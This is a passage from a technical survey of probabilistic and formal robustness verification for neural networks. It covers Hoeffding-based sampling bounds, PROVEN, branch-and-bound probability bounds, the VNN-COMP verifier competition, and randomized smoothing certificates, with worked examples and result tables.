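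gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that an average is wrong by more than 5 percentage points, and reports less than 0.16% for ships and lower values for the other classes. Hoeffding's inequality needs a range that certainly contains every local score. The natural range is 0 to 1, and with 100 images the inequality then limits the chance of a 5-point overestimate only to 61%. gRoMA instead uses a range of five standard deviations on either side of the mean, on the assumption that the scores are normally distributed.

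That assumption can't be right for ships. The reported 0.16% implies a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points around a mean of 99.52%, and a normal distribution with those values would put about 43% of the scores above 100%. The real scores must be bunched near 100% with a tail of much lower ones, and a sample of 100 images may not include the lowest. If scores can fall anywhere from 0 to 1, a 5-point margin at δ = 0.01 needs 922 images per class.

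Even a valid 5-point margin would be more than ten times the largest difference between the classes, so the experiment doesn't support a ranking. The margin also covers only the error from sampling images. If RoMA's normal curve underestimates the failure probability on most images of a class, averaging over more images doesn't remove that error. Levy and Perl present gRoMA to regulators as a guarantee that the score lies within a set margin of its true value, which assumes that the local scores are accurate and that the images are representative.

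### When deployment inputs differ from test inputs

All these estimates assume that the test inputs come from the same population as the inputs the system will receive. The gRoMA paper states this assumption and relies on a domain expert to supply representative images.

The total variation distance Λ between two populations is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of inputs under the two. Changing the population can raise both the mean failure probability and the share of fragile inputs by as much as Λ. Suppose p averages 0.001 in clear weather and 0.5 in fog, and the test set contains no fog. If 1% of deployment images are foggy, the mean is about 0.006, six times the estimate. Sampling more perturbations of clear images would not reveal this.

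Blohm and colleagues prove a version for their own guarantee. If the sample comes from a population at distance Λ from the real one, the limit ε/p_min becomes

(ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ)

| Λ | Limit with ε = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 12% |
| 0.005 | over 100% |

A shift of half a percentage point therefore removes the guarantee. In Blohm and colleagues' experiments, the distance between the distributions of noisy validation images and real photographs is probably close to 1, since real images use 256 brightness levels and Gaussian noise produces values in between. The proof requires only that the distributions of distance and confidence be similar, and these could be much closer than the distributions of images. They did not measure either gap, so the evidence that their guarantee applies to real images is the 211 consistent runs.

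An analyst who knows how often each condition will occur in deployment can combine the estimates for separate conditions into one mean. For example, if the measured failure rates are 0.001 in clear weather and 0.5 in fog, the analyst can calculate the mean for any expected amount of fog. Software reliability engineers use the term "operational profile" for a description of how often each kind of input occurs, and Zhao describes work that estimates one for a classifier by dividing the input space into parts. The mean weighted by this profile is close to the probability of failure per demand, which safety engineers already use. Zhao adds that system safety also depends on parts outside the network, such as backups and human oversight.

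Each condition needs its own fresh inputs. Bounding the mean at 0.001 in ten conditions at once, with δ = 0.01 overall, requires 6,905 inputs per condition with no failures. That many inputs may be hard to collect for fog at night. Reweighting also corrects only for the conditions the analyst has listed, and a new camera or an unfamiliar type of vehicle can change the inputs within each one.

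## PROVEN and branch and bound: bounding the failure probability without sampling

Every estimate of p so far depends on which perturbations or inputs the sampler drew, so it has some chance of error. An analyst who has the network's weights can instead prove bounds on p without sampling. PROVEN replaces the network with a linear function, whose behaviour under random noise is easy to bound. Branch and bound cuts the input region into boxes, proves what it can about each box, and adds up their probabilities. Both methods build on the bound propagation that deterministic certifiers use.

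### From a network to a weighted sum

Take one wrong label, and let g be the score of the original label minus the score of that wrong label. The wrong label wins or ties when g is zero or less. CROWN, a fast certifier, finds a linear function g_L that lies on or below g everywhere in the box of allowed perturbations. To do this, it replaces each ReLU with straight lines. If a unit's input z can range from −1 to 3, its output is never above the line 0.75(z + 1) and never below the line αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. Substituting such lines from the last layer back to the first leaves a weighted sum of the pixel changes:

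g(x′) ≥ g_L(x′) = μ + Σ aᵢ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)

Here μ is the value of the linear function at the unperturbed image x, and aᵢ is the weight of pixel i.

A deterministic certifier considers the worst case, where every pixel moves by the maximum ε in the harmful direction, and succeeds if μ is larger than ε·Σ|aᵢ|. In *PROVEN*, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018) ask how often random noise brings the sum down to zero. Wherever g is zero or less, g_L is too, so the probability that g_L ≤ 0 is an upper bound on the failure probability. A second linear function, which lies above g, gives a lower bound in the same way.

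If the pixel changes are independent, average zero and never exceed ε, Hoeffding's inequality for sums gives, for μ > 0,

P(g_L ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−μ² / (2ε²·Σaᵢ²))

Suppose an MNIST image has μ = 1 and ε = 0.1, and all 784 weights have magnitude 0.05. In the worst case the sum falls by 3.92, so the certifier cannot prove robustness. But Σaᵢ² is 1.96, so the formula bounds the failure probability at about 8 × 10⁻¹². The zero-failure rule would need more than 500 billion draws to establish the same bound at δ = 0.01.

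The formula covers only one wrong label, so bounding p requires summing the bounds for all the wrong labels, of which there are nine in digit classification.

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent, bounded noise. For normally distributed noise, the weighted sum is also normal, even if the pixels are correlated, so its tail has a simple formula. With only a few inputs, the analyst can compute the distribution of the sum directly by convolution, which combines the separate distributions one at a time. Rotation and blur fit none of these cases, because a single random parameter changes all the pixels together.

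### How far PROVEN extends a certificate

Weng and colleagues measured the largest ε at which the method could guarantee a failure probability of at most 0.0001, averaged over ten test images per network. They call this guarantee a "confidence" of 99.99%, which is unrelated to δ. The table shows results for ReLU networks with CROWN's tighter bounds.

| Network (layers × units) | No failures possible | Failure probability ≤ 0.0001 | Failure probability ≤ 0.95 | Gain at 0.0001 |
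|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 0.0582 | 76% |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 0.0240 | 0.0352 | 0.0360 | 47% |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.0130 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 11% |

For a purely linear classifier with 784 equal weights, allowing a failure probability of 0.0001 would multiply the radius by 6.5. The real gains are much smaller and shrink with depth, because the looseness of the linear bounds limits the method far more than the noise does. The linear function has to stay below g across the whole box, so it drops further below g as the box grows. In the fourth column, even allowing failures on 95% of perturbations barely extends the radius. At those radii, μ is close to zero, so the linear function can hardly show that the unperturbed image keeps its label. If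 pixel values span a range of 1, the CIFAR-10 radii are smaller than one brightness step of an ordinary image file.

The extra computation is small because the certifier has already produced the weights and only a few binary searches over ε remain. Weng and colleagues ran the experiments on a laptop.

To tighten the tail bound, *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026), which compares a network with a compressed copy of itself, replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which accounts for the variance of the noise. In the paper's one-input example, this raises the guaranteed probability that the two networks agree closely from 0.139 to 0.236. Computing the probability directly from the same linear bounds gives 0.778, so neither inequality is needed with one input. For PROVEN's deeper networks, a better inequality would gain little, because the radii at 0.0001 and 0.95 are already almost equal.

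### Normal noise outside the box

The linear bounds hold only inside the box, but normally distributed noise has no maximum and can fall outside it. Weng and colleagues limit each pixel's standard deviation to a third of ε so that 99.7% of the noise falls inside. That percentage is right for a single pixel, but with 784 independent pixels, the chance that all of them stay inside is 0.9973^784, or about 12%, and the bounds don't cover the other 88% of draws. The share inside is higher if the pixels are strongly correlated.

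A valid bound on the failure probability has to add the probability that the noise leaves the box. Keeping that added probability below 0.0001 for 784 independent pixels requires a standard deviation of at most about ε/5.3. The reported gains for normal noise do not include this correction.

### Branch and bound on two inputs

PROVEN uses one linear function for the whole region, whereas Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, divide the region into boxes. For each box, their algorithm computes a range that is guaranteed to contain the failure score s. No point in the box fails if the top of the range is below zero, and every point fails if the bottom is zero or more. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the box in two and computes a range for each part. At any stage, p is at least the total probability of the boxes where every point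 fails, and at most one minus the total probability of the boxes where no point fails.

Take a network with two inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, two ReLU units and the failure score

s = max(0, 4x₁ + x₂ − 1) − max(0, x₂ − x₁) − 2.2

Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, computes the smallest and largest value of each unit and combines them. For the whole square, it gives a range from −3.2 to 1.8, which is inconclusive. The next table shows three splits.

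| Split | New box | Range of s | Result | Bounds on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at x₁ = 0.5 | x₁ ≤ 0.5 | −3.2 to −0.2 | Safe | 0 to 0.5 |
| | x₁ ≥ 0.5 | −1.7 to 1.8 | Undecided | |
| 2, right half at x₂ = 0.5 | x₁ ≥ 0.5, x₂ ≤ 0.5 | −1.2 to 1.3 | Undecided | 0 to 0.5 |
| | x₁ ≥ 0.5, x₂ ≥ 0.5 | −1.2 to 1.8 | Undecided | |
| 3, upper right at x₁ = 0.75 | 0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.75, x₂ ≥ 0.5 | −1.2 to 0.8 | Undecided | 0.125 to 0.5 |
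| | x₁ ≥ 0.75, x₂ ≥ 0.5 | 0.05 to 1.8 | Every point fails | |

The true p is about 0.309. The remaining gap of 0.375 equals the area of the two undecided boxes, and more splits would shrink it.

Interval arithmetic overstates the range because it pairs the largest value of the first unit with the smallest value of the second, even if no input produces both. In the left half, it gives an upper bound of −0.2, although the highest score is −0.7. Boetius and colleagues use CROWN, whose linear bounds preserve some of the dependencies between the units, so they can decide larger boxes.

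The algorithm can handle non-uniform inputs as long as there is a formula for the probability of a box. Such formulas exist for independent inputs with known distributions and for many mixtures and Bayesian networks. Correlated normal inputs also work, because an extra linear layer at the front of the network can produce them from independent ones. The algorithm splits the most probable undecided boxes first to tighten the bounds quickly.

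Each pair of bounds is proved, so the analyst can inspect the bounds after any split and stop there. Boetius and colleagues also prove that the gap between the bounds shrinks to zero, provided that the decision boundary has zero probability and the method for choosing cuts does not neglect any input forever. If p equals θ exactly, the algorithm may never decide whether p ≤ θ. The implementation does not account for its own rounding errors.

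### Bounds for the collision-avoidance networks

Boetius and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six layers of 50 units each. They bounded the probability that an input drawn uniformly from a given region breaks one safety rule. The exact values come from ProVe_SLR, which runs until the count is complete.

| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact value | Time for exact value |
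|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

The bounds were computed on a desktop processor without a graphics card. They compare well with those from ε-ProVe, a tool whose upper bounds hold with 99.9% confidence. For N4,3, ε-ProVe took 65 seconds to reach an upper bound of 3.61%, while the proved bound was already tighter after 10 seconds.

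But sampling can do better than ε-ProVe. About 16,000 random draws would give an interval as narrow as the one-hour bounds for N4,3 at the same 99.9% confidence, and a network this small can process them in well under a second. At failure rates near 1%, proof takes thousands of times more computation than sampling, in exchange for removing a 0.1% chance of error.

A second experiment is closer to local robustness. Boetius and colleagues took 25 inputs, let two of the five input values vary by up to 5% of their range, and bounded the probability of each of the five possible outputs. The resulting 125 problems took 21 seconds on average and 209 seconds at most. An earlier tool, SpaceScanner, reportedly averaged 33 minutes on faster hardware.

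### Probabilistic hulls

Cutting boxes in half wastes effort when the decision boundary lies elsewhere. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses random samples to choose the cuts. Inside the most probable undecided box, the method draws points, favours those whose outputs lie near the safety limit, and fits a regression tree, which divides the box by a series of cuts so that the values within each part are similar. CROWN then tries to prove each part safe or unsafe. A part proven to be either is called a probabilistic hull. The samples only influence where the cuts fall, so the final bounds are still proven.

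The method assumes normally distributed inputs. The table gives the gap between the upper and lower bounds for nine ACAS Xu networks and four combinations of network and safety rule from a rocket-landing controller. ProbStar, the comparison method, tracks sets of inputs through the network exactly and works only with ReLU units.

| Problem | Inputs | Network | Gap, hulls | Gap, ProbStar | Time, hulls | Time, ProbStar |
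|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 × 50 units | 0.015 to 0.076 | 0.046 to 0.120 | 47 to 386 s | 145 to 747 s |
| Rocket lander | 9 | 5 × 20 units | 0.079 to 0.652 | 0.357 to 0.832 | 13 to 34 s | 117 to 225 s |

The hull method ran on a graphics card and ProbStar on processor cores, but the hull method was also faster when neither ran in parallel.

A gap of 0.652 leaves the failure probability almost undetermined. The gap can be this wide because the method stops once each undecided box is small, even if their total is large. The limit on the rocket problems was 0.001 per box, so at least 650 undecided boxes must have remained in that case.

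Li and colleagues also report that branch and bound reached its two-hour time limit on all nine ACAS Xu networks. Their version always cuts the longest side of a box, and they count a run as finished only when it meets their stopping rule. Boetius and colleagues choose the cut they estimate will tighten the bounds most, and they had gaps of about 0.016 after one minute on the three networks above. The two methods can't be ranked from these results because the input distributions and networks differ, but the time-outs are weak evidence of how well branch and bound can perform.

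### Counting failures in binarized networks

In a binarized network, every weight and activation is +1 or −1. If the inputs are also binary, a logical formula can describe the whole calculation, with one solution for each perturbed input that fails. The failure probability under uniform perturbations is then the number of solutions divided by the number of possible perturbed inputs. Baluta, Shen and colleagues took this approach in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (2019).

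Their count is approximate, and Boetius and colleagues group the method with those whose answers hold only with a chosen probability. Approximate counters of this kind add random parity conditions to the formula, each removing about half the solutions, until few enough remain to list. If 12 solutions remain after 20 conditions, the estimate is 12 × 2²⁰, or about 12.6 million. The randomness is in the conditions rather than in the choice of inputs, so, unlike in plain sampling, the relative error does not grow as failures become rarer. However, the formula grows with the network and can become too hard to solve.

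For small perturbations, an exact count can be made without a formula. A computer can run a small network on all of the about 80 million images produced by flipping at most three of the 784 pixels in a black-and-white digit. With five flips, the number rises to about 2.4 trillion.

### Why the number of boxes explodes

A box that the decision boundary crosses contains both safe and failing points, so it always stays undecided. The undecided boxes therefore cover the boundary, which is a surface of n − 1 dimensions when there are n inputs. If the boundary crosses the region at a slant, covering it with cubes of side h takes roughly (1/h)^(n−1) cubes, with a total probability of about h. A gap of 0.01 therefore takes around 100 cubes with two inputs, 100 million with five and 10^1566 with 784. A better certifier can decide larger boxes near the boundary, but it still cannot decide boxes that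 the boundary crosses.

Real networks can be easier to bound than this estimate implies if the output depends on only a few inputs. Boetius and colleagues measured how the running time grows with the number of input variables on census data, where a network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 and the property compares its predictions for men and women. All the inputs are discrete, so four variables allow 38,000 combinations and eight allow 2.4 billion. Checking every combination was faster than branch and bound for up to three variables and slower from four onwards. Branch and bound finished within 30 minutes for up to seven variables but took more than an hour for eight.

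With the number of variables fixed at four, network size hardly mattered, even with 10,000 units in one layer or ten layers of ten units. This may not hold in general, because the larger networks were no more accurate on this task and probably had equally simple boundaries.

Branch and bound can handle rare failures easily when the network has few inputs. Suppose a network has two inputs and its failures fill a square with sides of 0.001 in one corner of the unit square. If the certifier can prove each discarded half safe, 18 splits confine the failures to a square with sides of 1/512, which proves p ≤ 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. The zero-failure rule needs about 1.2 million draws without a failure to give the same bound at δ = 0.01. Because the true p is 10⁻⁶, about 70% of runs of that length would contain a failure and so would not give the bound.

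### Worst-case verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary verifiers check only whether any failure exists. They handle far more inputs, partly because they never have to cover the boundary between the safe and failing parts of a region. They stop if they find a failure, and a safe region contains no such boundary.

Worst-case verifiers can also split on whether a hidden ReLU unit outputs zero, instead of splitting the range of an input. Each split makes the network closer to linear, however many pixels the input has. The resulting pieces of the input region have slanted faces, but a worst-case verifier can still discard a safe piece without computing its size. A probabilistic verifier has to integrate over the piece to find its probability, and Boetius and colleagues identify the computation this requires as the obstacle to using the same technique.

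The annual competition VNN-COMP gives each tool a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025, tools gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and got none for a time-out. α,β-CROWN came first among seven ranked tools, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics card and adds cutting planes.

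The benchmarks show which problems the field attempts, though not which ones the tools solved:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Image generation | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 pixels |

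The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest image-generation network has 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and some VGG16 problems change a single pixel. The vision transformers are tiny by current standards, with two or three layers, and their accuracies are about 60%. Each pixel in their input images may change by only one brightness step. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, removed images for which an attack could succeed or a simple certifier could prove robustness.

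Two of the competing tools also relied on sampling. NNV, which came fifth, includes a conformal method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Two of NNV's developers, Hashemi and Sasaki, also worked on the conformal output sets for segmentation. SobolBox, which came last, searches for extreme outputs from spread-out sample points. If it finds no violation, it reports that the property holds, which its developer describes as a high-confidence but unsound answer. The competition scores both kinds of answer as claims that the property holds, although neither is a deterministic certification.

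The VNN-COMP organisers scheduled the next competition for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon. Wooding (2026) said in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* that the results would be final by then, so the 2025 ranking may already be out of date.

### Choosing between samples and proof

The next table compares the main approaches. The sizes come from published tests and are not hard limits.

| Approach | Access needed | Network size reached | Guarantee | What can go wrong | If inconclusive |
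|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | Labels | 87 million parameters (PRoA) | A bound on p with error probability δ | An unlucky sample, or a stopping rule that the bound does not allow | p may be near θ, or the sample too small |
| Multilevel splitting | Class scores, sometimes gradients | ResNet50 on ImageNet | An estimate of p, or a test that assumes ideal moves | The moves miss a separate failure region | A result of zero does not prove p = 0 |
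| PROVEN | Weights | 5 layers of 2,048 units | A proved bound on p for suitable noise | Noise outside the box, or dependent noise | The linear bounds are too loose |
| Probabilistic branch and bound, including hulls | Weights | 300 units with 5 inputs; 100 units with 9 | Proved lower and upper bounds on p | Rounding errors | The bounds are valid but too far apart |
| Worst-case verification | Weights | 138 million parameters attempted | No failure anywhere in the region | Rounding errors or software bugs | p may be zero or large |

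If the analyst can only query the network, sampling is the only choice. It is usually also the best choice for images when p is above about one in a million. Below that, counting failures takes a lot of computation, and multilevel splitting can be used to search for failures but not to rule them out.

Probabilistic branch and bound suits controllers with a handful of inputs, where the sensor noise follows a known distribution and the safety case allows no sampling error. PROVEN is worth trying whenever an analyst already runs a certifier such as CROWN, since it adds almost no computation and can prove very small bounds on the failure probability. However, PROVEN needs the noise to be mild and nearly independent across pixels.

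Worst-case verification is the right approach when the threat includes an attacker, and a successful proof removes the need to estimate p on the same region. If verification finds a counterexample instead, p is still unknown, and sampling can then show whether failures are common or rare.

Proof can also be combined with sampling. Suppose branch and bound proves 99% of the probability safe and leaves 1% undecided. The analyst can then sample only from the undecided boxes. If 4,603 draws produce no failures, the failure rate in those boxes is at most 0.001 at δ = 0.01. Since the boxes hold 1% of the probability, p is at most 0.00001. Sampling from the whole region would take about 460,000 draws to reach the same bound.

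## Randomized smoothing: a worst-case guarantee from random samples

Testing a fixed classifier on random samples cannot rule out a rare failure, and proving that none exists normally requires the network's weights. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by replacing the classifier with one that takes a vote over noisy copies of its input. The vote changes so gradually as the input moves that samples taken at one image limit how much the vote can differ at nearby images. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced the method as PixelDP, the defence on which Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise.

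### A vote over noisy copies

Let f be the original classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to x plus noise, where every pixel receives independent normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ:

g(x) = the label c that maximizes P(f(x + noise) = c)

Write p_A for the probability of the winning label. If p_A is above one half, g returns the same label for every image within a distance R of x, where

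R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Distance here is straight-line distance, and Φ⁻¹(p_A) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p_A. With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, R is 2.33 × 0.5, or about 1.16. If f also gives the winning label to x itself, then 1 − p_A is the failure probability p under Gaussian noise, so an upper bound on p gives a radius.

This formula assumes a single rival label receives all the remaining votes. The full theorem uses the runner-up's probability p_B and gives a radius of (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). If p_A is 0.45 and p_B is 0.10, the full theorem certifies a radius of 0.58σ, while the simpler formula can't certify any radius. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certification and security, states the full version with separate confidence bounds on both probabilities, but most work uses the simpler formula.

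### Why the worst case is a half-space

Suppose that f mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of x, and an attacker shifts the image by v. We know nothing else about f, so we have to consider the largest share it could mislabel after the shift.

The noisy copies of x and of x + v form two overlapping clouds. The ratio of the second cloud's density to the first's at any point depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of v, and it grows exponentially with that distance. The worst possible f mislabels 1% of the first cloud and as much of the second as possible, so the points it mislabels are those farthest in the direction of v. These points form a half-space, which is everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to v. The same argument gives the Neyman-Pearson lemma's most powerful statistical test.

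The boundary lies 2.33σ from x, because 1% of a normal distribution lies beyond that distance on one side of the mean. If the attacker moves the image towards the boundary by σ, the share of wrong labels rises to 9.2%. After a move of 2.33σ, the image is on the boundary, half the copies get the wrong label, and the vote is tied. No other classifier that mislabels 1% of the copies at x can reach a tie after a smaller move.

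Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius R cannot be improved without further knowledge of f. For any shift longer than R, there is a classifier with the same vote at x whose smoothed label changes. If f is linear, its failure region is a half-space, so smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged and R is the exact distance to its decision boundary.

### 100,000 samples that all agree

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it. It first draws 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies, counts how many receive that label, and computes the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on p_A. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the label and the radius; otherwise, it abstains. At δ = 0.001, at most one run in a thousand returns a radius within which g's label can change.

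If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.999931, and the radius is 3.81σ, the largest possible with 100,000 samples. Even a classifier that returns the same label for every image gets only this radius, although its true radius is infinite.

| Radius | Agreeing samples needed at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 301 |
| 3σ | 5,114 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |
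| 5σ | about 24 million |

Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 draws, which is less than half the exact number. Sampling error reduces the certified radius much less when some copies disagree. With 1,000 disagreements in 100,000 draws, the certified radius is 2.29σ, compared with 2.33σ if p_A were known to be 0.99.

A radius of 5σ corresponds to a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Multilevel splitting can estimate probabilities this small, so it might offer a way past the limit. Cohen and colleagues considered Webb and colleagues' splitting method but did not use it because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees. If the method's moves missed a failure region, the estimate of p would be too low and the radius too large.

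### The original network stays unprotected

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original classifier f. On MNIST with σ = 0.25, the noise in 784 pixels has a typical length of 7, so a noisy copy practically never lands within 0.5 of the original image. The classifier f could mislabel the image and everything within 0.5 of it without noticeably changing the vote, and g could still have a certified radius of 0.5 or more. An operator who certifies g and then deploys f to save time has no guarantee.

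Deploying g requires sampling for every prediction. The procedure draws noisy copies of the input, tests whether the leading label is significantly ahead of the runner-up, and abstains if it is not. With 100 copies split between two labels and δ = 0.001, the leading label needs at least 67 votes. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

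An attacker could deliberately cause these abstentions. Just inside the certified radius, the correct label may have only slightly more than half of the vote. The exact g would still return it, but a system using a finite sample will usually abstain. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning label keeps a clear lead.

The guarantee therefore has two sources of statistical error. Certification can overstate the radius, and each later prediction can return the wrong label, each with probability at most δ. If neither error occurs, the guarantee covers every perturbation up to the certified length, including any that an attacker designs with full knowledge of the network.

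### Two classifiers after smoothing

Baluta and colleagues use smoothing to explain why an analyst might care about the failure probability even when the threat is an attacker. In their illustration, the nearest adversarial example is farther away for classifier A than for classifier B, but B has the lower failure probability. After smoothing, only B returns the right label.

Suppose that in this example σ is 0.25. A's nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 0.3, and A mislabels 60% of noisy copies. B's nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 0.01, and B mislabels 1%. Smoothed B keeps the correct label within a radius of 0.58, which is 58 times the distance at which B itself can fail. If A gives the same wrong label to all of the 60%, smoothed A returns that label everywhere within a radius of 0.06.

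When choosing a classifier to smooth, the analyst should therefore compare failure probabilities, not distances to the nearest adversarial example. The failure probability p has to be measured against the correct label and under the same Gaussian noise as the smoothed classifier uses. This formula does not give a radius from a p measured under uniform pixel noise or random rotations, even if that p is low.

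Smoothing does not necessarily reduce errors under random perturbations. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* reports an experiment in which smoothing made classifiers more robust to attack but usually slightly raised their error rate on randomly perturbed images. Although smoothing makes the vote stable, the classifier still misclassifies any image on which the vote is wrong.

### Accuracy and computing time

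A classifier trained only on clean images performs poorly on very noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with Gaussian noise. The next table gives their 2019 results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that receive the correct label and a certified radius at least as large as the one listed.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of g | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
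| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 37% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 19% | 57% (as printed) | 0.5 (as printed) |
| 3 | 12% | 44% | 1 |

The σ printed for radius 2 must be a mistake, because 100,000 samples at σ = 0.5 can certify a radius of at most 1.91. The 19% probably comes from σ = 1, where ordinary accuracy is 44%. More noise raises the largest radius that samples can certify but hides more of the image, so ordinary accuracy falls.

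The radii are small in terms of individual pixels. A perturbation of length 1 can change one colour value of one pixel across its whole range, or 1,000 values by 8 brightness steps each. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph, it changes each value by about two thirds of a step. Covering the whole ±0.1 box of the MNIST example would require a radius of 2.8, the distance from the centre to a corner. Certifying that radius with 100,000 samples requires σ of at least 0.73, which is heavy noise on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

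Recent figures are better than those from 2019, but smoothing still reduces accuracy. Zargarbashi and colleagues certified a ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5 with 2,000 samples per image. It classified 60.0% of images correctly with some positive radius, and 47.6% with a radius of at least 0.5. They also tested a vision transformer on images that a diffusion model had first denoised, so the transformer needed no training on noisy images. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose to 51.6%. The transformer's smoothed label was stable at some positive radius for 91.8% of images but was also correct for only 59.4%, so nearly a third of all images had a certified wrong label.

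The best deterministic result listed is 41.2% at a radius of 0.14, from LipNeXt, a network designed to give both a label and a certificate in a single pass. The smoothed ResNet-50 reached 56.1% at that radius, but its certificates need far more computation than LipNeXt's and, unlike LipNeXt's, have a small probability of being wrong.

In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on one GPU. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that certifying the 50,000 images of the standard test set would take over 1,500 GPU-hours at that rate. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces sampling in the image space with calculations in a much smaller space of class probabilities. It reports stronger certificates with nearly a tenth of the computation, without training on noisy images.

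### Stopping before 100,000

Many applications need to know only whether the radius is at least some r, which requires far fewer samples than measuring the largest radius. This means testing whether p_A is above Φ(r/σ). For r = σ the threshold is 0.841, and 40 copies are enough to pass it at δ = 0.001 if they all agree, so the other 99,960 are unnecessary.

Voráček's betting sequence suits this task because the analyst does not know in advance how many samples an image needs. On CIFAR-10, it needed at most a few thousand samples on average. The saving in samples disappears when the analyst wants a precise value for p_A. Narrowing the interval to a width of 0.01 took about 200,000 samples on average, compared with about 770,000 for an earlier adaptive method.

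Voráček also removes the slack that whole-number counts leave in the Clopper-Pearson bound. His version draws one extra random number and uses it to interpolate between neighbouring bounds, so the error probability is exactly δ. With 100,000 agreeing samples, a typical draw raises the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. The radius also depends partly on the extra random number, which is unrelated to the image.

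### Predicting the vote from one pass

Park and colleagues try to avoid sampling at deployment. They record the votes on a set of training images in advance, then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote from the clean image. On separate calibration images, they compare the surrogate's estimates of p_A with lower bounds from real sampling. They choose an offset large enough to cover nearly all the overestimates and subtract it from every later prediction. If the result is above one half, they can compute a radius from it after a single pass.

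Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing, which used up to 10,000 passes per image. After about 100,000 images, the computation saved equals the computation needed to build the surrogate.

The guarantee is weaker than ordinary smoothing's because it holds on average over new images from the same population as the calibration images, and images altered by an attacker do not come from that population. The radius computed at a clean image correctly describes how g would label altered versions of it, but the deployed system sends those versions to the surrogate, and the calibration does not cover the surrogate's answers on them.

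### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues extend the calibration to altered images. Their proxy certificate takes the label from a vote over 50 noisy copies, as ordinary smoothing can, then runs the network on one more. It accepts the label if the network's score for that label on the extra copy is above a cut-off. This requires 51 passes, compared with 2,000 for their full procedure.

To set the cut-off, they run the full certificate once on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and note which ones it refuses. Only those images can count as false approvals. If the goal is to limit false approvals to 5% of altered inputs, the rate on clean calibration images has to be lower, because an attacker can raise the chance of approval by moving the image. The half-space argument gives the permitted rate for attacks of length up to r:

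permitted rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

The table shows this rate for σ = 0.5, together with the certified accuracies for the ResNet-50.

| Radius r | Permitted rate | Certified accuracy, full smoothing | Certified accuracy, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.50 | 0.41% | 47.6% | 28.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | 41.1% | not reported |

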